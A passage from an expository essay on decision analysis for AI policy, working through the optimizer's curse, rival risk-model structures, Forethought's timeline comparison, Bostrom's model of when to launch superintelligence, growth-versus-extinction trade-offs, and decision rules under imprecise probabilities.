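This correction depends on the prior, which may be as contested as the forecasts. The speculative policy ranks first again if the prior's standard deviation is above 19.5, or if the standard deviation stays at 5 but the mean is above 7.4. Two analysts could accept the same estimates and error figures and still rank the policies differently, because one thinks policies of this kind vary much more in value.

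With enough comparable options, the analyst can estimate the prior from the options themselves. If the estimates for many policies have a variance of 125 and their errors have a variance of 100, the true values have a variance of about 25, which gives the standard deviation of 5 used above. This is part of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. According to the post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler use this approach, as does a similar paper by the post's author. Mudd and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that their version reduced bias more than existing methods did, both in simulations and in evaluations at Meta.

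AI policies are harder to treat this way because there are few of them, they differ greatly, and hardly any have known results. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* criticizes the use of such corrections under this kind of poorly understood uncertainty. It argues that they are often unrealistic and that expressing all uncertainty as precise probabilities is a mistake. This is a good reason not to treat the 6.9 as exact, but a weaker reason for using the raw estimates, because ranking by those amounts to assuming an extremely wide prior. An analyst can instead report the prior at which the order changes, 19.5 in this case, so that readers can judge whether policies vary that much.

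Errors that add the same amount to every policy's estimate don't affect the ranking, just as shared payoffs don't. The ranking is most at risk from errors specific to one policy, such as an optimistic guess about how well companies would comply with a new law.

### When the equation is wrong

An analyst can widen every input distribution and still be using the wrong equation. Weitzman's example is the function that converts warming into economic damage. Most climate-economy models multiply consumption by 1/(1 + γT²), where T is the warming and γ is a constant fitted to moderate temperatures. He prefers exp(−γT²). When both are fitted to a loss of 2.5 percent at 2.5 °C, the losses at 5 °C are 9.3 and 9.6 percent respectively, too close to distinguish with any data. At 20 °C they are 62 and 80 percent.

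Suppose a policy costs 0.7 percent of consumption and its only effect is to remove a 1 percent chance of 20 °C. It saves an expected 0.62 percent under the usual function, which is less than it costs, and 0.80 percent under Weitzman's, which is more. The choice of function can therefore determine whether the policy is worth its cost, even if everyone agrees on the probability of every temperature.

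Relying on a single model can also make results look too certain. Heal and Millner describe work by Burke and colleagues (2011), who reanalyzed seven studies of the economic effects of climate change, most of which used just one climate model. When they recalculated the results with the full range of models, the 95 percent intervals became up to five times as wide, and the central estimates also changed.

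Some model errors are programming mistakes. One in the program behind Smith and Winkler's original paper produced an average overestimate of 0.22 instead of 0.54 for true values spaced one standard deviation apart. The corrected overestimates are much larger, but they still fall as the spacing grows. The mistake did not affect the paper's figures for the chances of choosing the best option.

Changing the structure of an AI risk model can change its estimate even when the opinions behind it stay the same. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps, all of which must occur for AI to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't include when they occur. A reanalysis written for an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy added timing by simulating thousands of histories. The outcome of each history depends on whether an AI catastrophe, a solution to the alignment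 problem (making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) or an unrelated disaster comes first. The probabilities and dates came mainly from a survey of people concerned with AI risk.

On the survey's figures, the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was 9.8 percent in the original structure and 6.7 percent in the race. The median dates were 2054 to 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for a solution, so a model that used only the medians would always have the solution arrive too late, although about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first. Part of the 3.1-point fall is not an improvement, because in some histories a nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian government came first. The result also depends on treating alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely, which the essay's author regards as a weakness.

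A change in the level of risk need not change a ranking. A policy that cuts the risk by a fifth is better than one that cuts it by a tenth, whether the risk is 9.8 percent or 6.7 percent. The model's structure matters more when it changes a policy's effect. In Carlsmith's structure, postponing AI achieves nothing unless it alters one of the steps, whereas in the race, a delay gives researchers more time to solve alignment. The essay's author calculated that each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future, but doubted that the model was good enough to support the figure. The table applies that figure, without adjusting for this doubt, to a ten-year delay and compares the delay with the two invented policies. Benefits are in percentage points.

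| Policy | Original structure | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Cut AI risk by a fifth | 1.96 | 1.34 |
| Cut AI risk by a tenth | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Delay AI by ten years | 0 | about 1 |

The first policy ranks first in both columns, but the other two swap places. The lower values in the race can also change whether a policy is better than doing nothing. If cutting the risk by a fifth has drawbacks equivalent to 1.5 points, it is worthwhile in the original structure but not in the race.

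The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has raised a more basic objection to Carlsmith's structure, in which catastrophe happens only if every step goes wrong. Soares thinks that catastrophe may be the default and that many things must go right to prevent it. If catastrophe requires six failures, each with a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones, the risk is 26 percent, but it is 74 percent if safety requires six successes with those same probabilities.

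The analyst can give each rival structure a credence, as with rival timelines. Cutting the risk by a tenth scores 0.98 higher than the delay in the original structure and about 0.33 lower in the race, so the delay ranks higher only if the analyst's credence in the race is above about 75 percent. This method covers only the structures that somebody has thought of. Robust control allows for some of the others by seeking policies that still perform acceptably if the true model lies within a stated distance of the analyst's own.

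## What models of AI policy show about rival assumptions

Several models compare AI policies by putting numbers on disputed quantities. Their authors chose those numbers, and nobody has tested the resulting rankings against outcomes. Readers can still use the models to find out which assumptions change a ranking, especially by rerunning the arithmetic with other inputs.

### Aiming work at 2027, 2035 or 2045

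Forethought compares work aimed at three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027 (short timelines), 2035 (medium) and 2045 (long). The benefit of work that reduces the risk of an AI takeover is R × V, where R is how much the work lowers the probability of a takeover and V is the value of the future if no takeover happens. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth less if the future is likely to go badly for some other reason, though people arguing about timelines often concentrate on R.

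Mia and Will, who wrote the note, estimated V separately. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in a near-best future and that four things must go right to reach one. The table gives their probabilities in percent, Mia's first. Each is conditional on no takeover and on success in the rows above it.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76 / 80.1 | 80 / 86.5 | 75 / 80.1 |
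| No other catastrophe | 97 / 98.5 | 96 / 97 | 95 / 95.5 |
| People with good enough values have power | 57 / 16 | 65 / 19.5 | 55 / 13.7 |
| No failure to reflect well or to reconcile rival values | 50 / 34.5 | 55 / 41.6 | 40 / 40.1 |
| V, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Work aimed at 2027 has the larger benefit if R(2027)/R(2035) is greater than V(2035)/V(2027). The second ratio is 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 for Mia and 1.54 for Will, which Forethought summarizes as a difference of 30 to 50 percent. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point on medium timelines would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on short ones to achieve the same benefit. The ratio for medium and long timelines, V(2035)/V(2045), is 1.93 for Mia and 1.58 for Will. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which would lower her 1.93 to 1.75 without changing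 the order of the scenarios.

These thresholds don't account for how likely each scenario is. If a researcher thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely as the 2035 one, she can halve them, to about 0.65 and 0.77. She should then aim her work at the 2027 scenario even if she would achieve somewhat less there than in the 2035 one.

Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who already know the field can plausibly beat the threshold of 1.3 to 1.5, because short timelines leave little time to train anyone else. It is less convinced about funders, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well quickly, and a later, slower takeoff might let funders hire large numbers of AI workers. Its advice to the two groups depends on judgement, since the appendix gives no figures for R in either case.

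A donor who can save money faces a higher threshold than a researcher, who can't save a year of work for later. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If a donor's money grew at those rates for the eight years from 2027 to 2035, each dollar would become $2.14 or $5.96. If returns didn't diminish, a dollar spent for 2027 would have to cut the risk 2.8 times as much as a dollar spent for 2035 under the slower growth rate and Mia's ratio, or 9.2 times as much under the faster rate and Will's ratio. Diminishing returns would lower both thresholds.

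### The judgements behind Forethought's estimates

Mia's V for 2027 is almost five times Will's, mainly because she is far more optimistic that people with good enough values will have power. This hardly affects the ranking, because her optimism applies to all three dates and most of it cancels when she divides one V by another.

Forethought thinks short timelines are less valuable mainly because of extreme concentration of power, and long timelines mainly because of the influence of authoritarian governments such as China's. Mia's first row shows how these two worries make the middle date look best. She puts the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to dominate every rival) at 10, 30 and 50 percent for the three dates, and thinks about half of those cases end in extreme concentration of power. That adds 5, 15 and 25 points of risk. For the United States,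 she multiplies the chance of dominance by the risk of a coup, both of which fall across the three dates. That adds about 19, 6 and 2 points.

Yet this row raises V by only 5 percent for Mia and 8 percent for Will between 2027 and 2035. Most of the difference comes from the last two conditions. Without them, the medium scenario's advantage over the short one shrinks to 4 percent for Mia and 6 percent for Will. Mia calls her numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and Will was particularly unsure about the last row. Chinese influence also affects these rows, so the China explanation may be right, but the result depends on the estimates that the authors trust least. They acknowledge that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first.

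The ranking also depends on the goal of the work, so two people with identical timelines can aim at different dates. Forethought considers efforts to improve the future if no takeover happens, such as preventing AI-assisted coups. Their expected benefit is the improvement multiplied by the probability of avoiding takeover, which Forethought expects to be higher on longer timelines. It can't tell whether the improvements are easier or harder to make on longer timelines, so it tentatively favours 2045 for this work. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60 percent for 2027 and 80 percent for 2045, work aimed at 2027 would have to improve the future by a third more to have the same expected benefit.

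### Launching superintelligence now or never

Forethought takes the arrival date as given. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks which date would be best for people alive today if somebody could choose it. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately with never launching it.

Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. This is the world's life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, minus its median age, which is just over 30, with some rounding. If a launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching gives the longer life expectancy if

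(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent. The threshold depends on the medical forecast as well as on the model's values. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, launching would be better only below a risk of 33 percent.

### How long to wait for safer AI

Waiting may reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls continuously at a rate r as safety research advances. Expected remaining years of life for a launch at time t are

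E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts years lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch, the chance that it succeeds, and the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives Bostrom's best delay. His solution amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

and launching at once if it is already lower. The initial risk affects how long it takes to reach p*, but not p* itself.

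The table gives delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with p* added in the second column. For an initial risk of 95 percent and yearly progress of 1 percent, the paper's published table lists 14.3 years, which a commenter identified as an error. The formula gives 31.4 years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at or below | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
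| None | 97% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 0.1% | 93% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

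Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an earlier launch than moderate progress does. If progress is slow, a year's wait removes too little risk to make up for the 2.5 percent of people who die during it. If progress is fast, p* is much lower, but the risk falls to that level quickly. With an initial risk of 50 percent, launching now is best if progress is below about 2.3 percent a year. Above that rate, the best delay rises to 9.6 years at about 8 percent a year, then falls.

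An analyst therefore can't just average forecasts of safety progress. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent, and of two equally credible experts, one expects it to fall by 1 percent a year and the other by 50 percent. The first would launch now and the second would wait 3.9 years. Using the average rate, 25.5 percent, gives a delay of 6.4 years, longer than either expert wants. If the analyst instead averages the expected years of life under the two forecasts for each possible launch date, and picks the date with the highest average, the delay is about 3.5 years.

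The length of a delay is also a poor measure of what is at stake. With 10 percent yearly progress and an initial risk of 20 percent, waiting the recommended 8 months adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120. With the same progress but an initial risk of 50 percent, waiting 9.4 years adds about 210 years to a life expectancy of 700. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, that wait instead reduces life expectancy by 88 years. Someone choosing only between that wait and an immediate launch should wait if her credence in the faster rate is above 88/(88 + 210), about 30 percent.

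### Discounting and the quality of life

Bostrom next varies how much future years count. A discount rate of ρ a year changes the risk threshold for launching now rather than never to

1 − (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ).

At a 3 percent discount rate, the highest acceptable risk of a failed launch falls from 97 to 44 percent. Discounting makes people less willing to launch because nearly all the benefit comes centuries from now, while a failed launch would take away the next few decades of their lives. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to 72 percent.

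The next table shows the best delay for an initial risk of 50 percent. The last row adds diminishing returns, so ten more years matter less to someone who would otherwise live 1,390 years than to someone who would live 30.

| How years of life count | No safety progress | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | Now | Now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounted at 3% | Never | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
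| Discounted, and life after launch twice as good | Now | Now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, with diminishing returns | Now | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Whether people with these four attitudes need to settle their differences about values depends on the forecast rate of progress. At 50 percent a year, they would all choose dates within nine months of each other. At 1 percent, their choices range from now to 29 years from now, even though they agree about the risk and how fast it falls.

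The effect of discounting also depends on how good life would be after a launch. A higher discount rate always favours waiting if life would be no better than it is now, but favours launching sooner if life would be much better, because people who care mainly about the near future want the improvement to start soon.

### Pauses after the technology exists

Bostrom sums up his results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that it is best to reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before using it widely. His model assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. In one version, the risk falls by 10 percent a year until AGI exists, then at a rate of 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent for one year, 10 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. The table gives the best pause for this version, with the 3 percent discount and diminishing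 returns.

| Years until AGI exists | Initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |
| 20 | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Longer timelines shorten the pause because research has already removed much of the risk by the time AGI exists. But several answers repeat because the model divides safety progress into phases. The first, a burst of progress, lasts 0.3 years (3.6 months), the second ends after 1.3 years, and the third after 6.3. Bostrom's full table of eight scenarios and seven initial risks contains 44 pauses, and 32 of them end exactly when one of these phases does. The case for a short pause therefore depends on his assumption that the burst of progress will be short. This is a reasonable guess, but no one has yet observed how safety research goes once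 AGI exists.

If a decision maker could also speed up the arrival of AGI, whether she should would depend on the initial risk. When AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20 percent, the model's best plan is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which puts the launch 3.7 years earlier than it would be without intervention. When the initial risk is 80 percent, the best plan is to wait the full five years and then pause for three more.

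Bostrom also models a decision maker who uses test results to decide when to launch. The decision maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely, and each test fails with a probability equal to the true risk at the time. Launching early after good results and waiting after bad ones raises expected utility by 0.06 to 3.6 percent over the best fixed pause. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

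### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's choice to consider only existing people has drawn the most criticism. Commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Another commenter argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim this moral view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible one. He added that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one.

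A further comment tested how much the restriction matters by rerunning the model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and 10 percent yearly progress, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. By then the risk of extinction has fallen to about 6 percent, compared with 19 percent at Bostrom's preferred date. These people still have a life expectancy of about 1,008 years.

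Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait longer. Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger of launching against other threats to humanity that superintelligence could remove. If those threats carry a yearly extinction risk of h, and the risk from launching falls at a rate r, the best time to launch is when the launch risk reaches h/(h + r). Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 percent and again falls by 10 percent a year. If h is 0.1 percent (an invented figure), the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 0.9 percent, after 29 years. If h is 1 percent, the wait is about 8 years, so the forecast of other dangers still matters. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors should accept more risk, which fits the gap between his figures and Bostrom's.

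Other critics dispute the list of outcomes. One argues that a nearly aligned AI, or one aligned only with the powerful, could leave many people in inescapable servitude, which might be worse than death. If such a failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, launching now would be better than never launching only if the risk of failure were below 1,360/2,800, or about 49 percent.

Another commenter complains that Bostrom treats other routes to longer life as a side issue. The complaint matters because his case for urgency depends on the death rate without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, p* would fall from 19 to 10 percent at 10 percent yearly progress. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the best delay would grow from 9.4 to 15.3 years. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but notes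 that it has been slow.

### Economic growth against extinction risk

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice with economic growth as the main benefit. In his 2024 model, as Bostrom summarizes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

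A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why. Let g be the yearly growth in consumption while the AI runs, δ the yearly extinction risk, and u(c) the value of living a year with consumption c. If consumption stays constant once the AI stops, the planner should keep running it as long as

g/δ > u(c) / [c × u′(c)].

The right-hand side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further growth. Suppose g is 10 percent, δ is 1 percent, and a year of life is now worth six years of consumption. Like η in Weitzman's model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

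| γ | Years to run the AI | Total extinction risk | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 55 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.4% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 1.3 |

A planner with γ = 1 accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, while one with γ = 3 stops running the AI after less than two and a half years. The risk forecast can matter just as much. If δ is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is less than 6, so the planner should not run the AI at all for any γ in the table.

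Bostrom reports that the tolerable risk rises greatly if the AI also reduces mortality. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they can directly offset the years lost to extinction. This helps explain why Bostrom's own model, in which the benefit is longer life, can justify such large risks.

Jones argued in 2016 that richer societies may do best to restrain growth or redirect innovation towards safety, because extra years of life keep their value as people get richer while extra consumption does not. Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same mechanism in 2020 to argue for faster growth. He suggests that humanity can already build extremely dangerous technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster, so growing quickly through this stage may improve its long-run chances of survival even if it raises near-term risk. In both arguments,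 wealth makes safety more attractive, but which policy ranks first depends on whether the danger comes mainly from growth itself or from spending too long in the dangerous stage.

### Expert opinions in a single model

These models use one or two people's estimates, but in 2023 the Modelling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project built an interactive model that combines the views of many people. It runs in Analytica, which displays models as diagrams of linked variables, and starts from Carlsmith's chain of steps to catastrophe. For each step, users can enter their own probability or select those of experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report. They can also weight the result against general considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe were wrong.

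The reviewers' median estimates imply a risk of about 9 percent. When the modellers made each of Carlsmith's original probabilities more uncertain, the median risk fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, but the mean hardly changed. To see how this can happen, suppose catastrophe requires two independent steps, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The product is then 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.81, with a median of 0.09 and a mean of 0.25. Expected value uses the mean, so an analyst who used the median here would set the value of a policy that prevents the catastrophe almost two thirds too low.

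MTAIR's builders hoped that such models would help people estimate the value of policies, but this one's main output is the probability of catastrophe. To compare two policies, users must decide how each would change the probabilities of the steps. The ranking is the same on every expert's numbers if each policy cuts a step's probability by a given proportion, like the cuts of a fifth and a tenth considered earlier, but it may differ between experts if the cuts are a fixed number of percentage points. For an expert who gives two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, taking 10 points off the first lowers the total risk by 11 percent, while taking 10 points off the second halves it. An expert who gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 would rank the two policies in the reverse order.

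In a successor project, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) uses language models to convert written arguments into Bayesian networks, and reports that this reduces weeks of work to minutes. Meyer lists policy evaluation among the system's uses but calls its validation preliminary. Faster conversion would let an analyst compare a policy across many people's arguments, but the probabilities would be as disputed as the texts they came from.

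### Forecasts, values and policy effects compared

Bostrom's model can be used to roughly compare disagreements about forecasts with disagreements about values, because both affect the same delay. In the baseline used here, the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and all years of life count equally.

| Change to the baseline | Kind of input | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 8 months |
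| Initial risk of 5% | Forecast | None |
| Initial risk of 50% | Forecast | 9.4 years |
| Risk falls by 1% a year | Forecast | None |
| Risk falls by 50% a year | Forecast | 2.6 years |
| 3% discount rate | Values | 2.6 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after launch twice as good | Forecast and values | None |
| People give up 10% of life expectancy for future generations | Values | 11 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, with other risks of 0.1% a year | Forecast and values | 29 years |

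The date depends most on whose interests count, and then on the initial risk. This order depends on how far each input varies, and there is no neutral way to decide whether raising the risk from 20 to 50 percent is a bigger change than starting to care about future generations. In the growth example, changing either kind of input could lead to stopping the AI almost immediately. In Forethought's comparison, a twofold difference in the probabilities of the scenarios outweighs both authors' estimates of V, but changing the aim from preventing takeover to improving the future can also change which date ranks first.

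The effects of actual policies get the least attention in these models. Bostrom assumes that a decision maker can set the launch date directly, and stresses that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy. He lists many ways in which a pause could backfire, but doesn't assign them probabilities. A pause could move development to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, for example, or become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to give up some of its head start by pausing, because such a pause ends by itself when competitors catch up. A government moratorium could last longer and brings more of these dangers, and a strictly enforced international ban is especially at risk of never ending.

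Even so, the model can show how much each pause could backfire and still be better than launching immediately. In the baseline case, the 8-month pause gains so little that it would do more harm than good if it left the risk at launch just 0.06 percentage points higher than Bostrom assumes. The 9.4-year pause for an initial risk of 50 percent has a much larger margin. It should cut the risk to 19 percent, but it would still be better than launching immediately if the risk fell only to 37 percent.

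## Decision rules for a set of distributions

When forecasters disagree and no single weighting of their forecasts is defensible, an analyst can test a policy ranking against many probability distributions. The distributions she is willing to admit form a credal set, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens to a committee whose members each have precise opinions but disagree. Sometimes the set is enough to rank the policies. Otherwise the analyst needs a further rule, and different rules can lead to different choices even when the payoffs and forecasts are the same.

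### Checking a ranking at the extreme points

Suppose the analyst admits several forecasters' joint distributions and every linear pool of them. The expected-value gap between two policies under a pool is a weighted average of the gaps under the forecasters' own distributions, so it lies between the smallest and largest of those gaps. If one policy leads under every forecaster's distribution, it also leads under every pool, so the ranking is robust. The analyst needs to run the model only on the set's extreme points, the distributions that are not pools of other members. If the policy leads under some of these and trails under others, the analyst can't rank the two policies from the set alone.

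In Cook's spending model, schedule A scores 0.213 if timelines are short and 0.127 if they are medium, while schedule B scores 0.178 and 0.172. Suppose the funder's credence in short timelines, q, could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. A's expected lead over B is 0.08q − 0.045, which is −0.013 at q = 0.4 and +0.027 at q = 0.9, so the set of distributions doesn't rank the two schedules. If the range started at 0.6, A would lead by 0.003 to 0.027, so its ranking above B would be robust.

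The same check works when the dispute is about how two inputs are correlated. Policy X trails policy Y by 3 if short timelines and fast takeoff never occur together, and leads by 2 if they always do, so two runs are enough to show that the ranking depends on the correlation.

It also works when a forecaster gives only a few percentiles. If a forecaster gives AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by year 3 and a 50 percent chance by year 10, the chance of arrival before year 8 could be anything from 10 to 50 percent. For the funder choosing between the slow and quick programmes, the slow programme's lead over the quick one then ranges from +6.2 to −1.

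If advisers also disagree about values, the analyst must keep each adviser's probabilities together with that adviser's values. In the subsidy example, both advisers expected a net value of 7, but combining her probabilities with his values gives −9, which neither of them believes. Nau (2006) notes in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that analysts often assess probabilities and values separately and then pair them arbitrarily, which he says has no compelling basis in the axioms of choice.

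The extreme-point check works for the gap between two fixed policies, but not for every quantity an analyst might want. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives a counterexample that can be read as a choice about a law. The law's benefit depends on two unknowns, and a free study would reveal the first, which is equally likely to be good or bad. If the first is good, the law yields 3 when the second is favourable and −1 when it is unfavourable. If the first is bad, the law yields 1 or −2. The study is worth nothing at either extreme, because the government should always pass the law if the second unknown is certain to be favourable and never pass it if the second is certain to be unfavourable. But if the chance of the unfavourable value is 4/7, the law breaks even on average and is worth passing only after a good result, so the study is worth about 0.36.

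### Policies that survive unanimity and E-admissibility

Under the unanimity rule, one policy ranks above another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. A policy is maximal if no alternative ranks above it. Nau shows that a rule of this kind follows from standard axioms of rational choice if we drop the requirement that people be able to compare any two options.

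A and B are both maximal for credences from 0.4 to 0.9, but that doesn't make them equally good. If they were, a small bonus would make B better than A. Adding 0.005 to both of B's payoffs only moves the break-even credence from 0.5625 to 0.625, so A still has the higher expected value above 0.625. B would need a bonus of more than 0.027 to lead throughout the range.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed that people keep the status quo unless a change has higher expected value under every distribution. Two funders with identical forecasts and values would then stay with different policies if one already followed A and the other B. The rule may suit a government that finds it disruptive to change course. It is less helpful for AI policy, where it is often unclear whether the status quo means the present law or the present pace of development.

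E-admissibility is stricter and requires a policy to have the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. With only two policies this is the same as maximality, so A and B both pass. With more policies, the two rules can differ. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) demonstrates this with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28 and 70 percent. The table also includes interval dominance, a weaker test that removes an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest.

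| Bet | If heads | If tails | Range of expected values | Tests survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | All three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | All three |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | All three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance, maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Interval dominance keeps bet 6 because its range of expected values overlaps all the others. But bet 1 has a higher expected value than bet 6 at every admissible chance of heads, so comparing ranges can keep an option that a direct comparison would remove. Readers can make the same mistake when an analyst publishes a separate range for each policy, because two ranges don't show how far apart the policies' expected values are under the same forecast.

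Bet 5 is maximal because no single bet beats it under every distribution in the set, but it is not the best bet under any of them. Choosing bet 2 with 20 percent probability and bet 3 with 80 percent has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is better than bet 5's 2.35. Troffaes takes this as a reason to prefer E-admissibility. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, also examines what a rule can miss by comparing options only two at a time.

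The invented compromise schedule C scores 0.200 if timelines are short and 0.160 if they are medium. For credences from 0.4 to 0.9, C always beats B, so B is no longer maximal or E-admissible once C is added. If the range starts at 0.3 instead, all three schedules are E-admissible, but C is best only between about 0.35 and 0.72. Someone who checked only the range's endpoints would find B and A and wrongly discard C.

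### Worst expected value and largest regret

A funder who must choose between A and B needs a rule that goes further. One option is to pick the policy whose lowest expected value over the set is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. Another is to pick the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a policy's expected value falls below that of the best available policy under the same distribution.

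| | Schedule A | Schedule B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at a credence of 0.4 | 0.1614 | 0.1744 | |
| Expected value at a credence of 0.9 | 0.2044 | 0.1774 | |
| Worst expected value | 0.1614 | 0.1744 | B |
| Largest regret | 0.013 | 0.027 | A |

The rules disagree because only the regret rule counts A's advantage at high credences. The worst-case rule selects B because A and B both do worst at 0.4, and B is better there. The regret rule selects A because the funder would forgo 0.027 by choosing B if 0.9 is right, but only 0.013 by choosing A if 0.4 is right.

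For these two schedules, applying each rule is equivalent to picking a credence. For the worst-case rule, that credence is 0.4, the lower limit. For the regret rule, it is 0.65, the midpoint of the range, which is above the break-even credence of 0.5625. A rule usually credited to the economist Leonid Hurwicz gives a weight α to each policy's worst expected value and 1 − α to its best. Here that is equivalent to a credence of 0.9 − 0.5α, so the funder chooses A if α is below 0.675 and B if it is above. A moderately cautious funder with an α of 0.6 would choose A, as under the regret rule.

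Each rule can be sensitive to things that seem irrelevant. If the only forecaster below 0.6 leaves the panel, the worst-case rule switches from B to A, even though there is no new evidence about AI. The regret rule can change its choice when an option that nobody will take is added. Suppose schedule D spends almost nothing early and scores 0.140 if timelines are short and 0.230 if they are medium. At a credence of 0.4, D has an expected value of 0.194, which raises A's largest regret to about 0.033. B's stays at 0.027, and D's is 0.055. Adding D therefore switches the rule's choice from A to B, even though the rule ranks D last.

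If C replaces D on the list, the rules no longer conflict, because C has both the highest worst-case expected value (0.176) and the lowest maximum regret (0.008). A funder whose rules disagree about two policies should therefore look for a third policy before debating which rule is correct.

### Smooth ambiguity aversion

The worst-case rule uses only one distribution for each policy, however implausible that distribution may be. In 2005, Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule that uses them all but gives extra weight to bad results. Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, present it for choosing among climate policies when scientists have several models. The decision maker chooses the policy a that maximises

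Σ μₘ Φ(EVₘ(a)),

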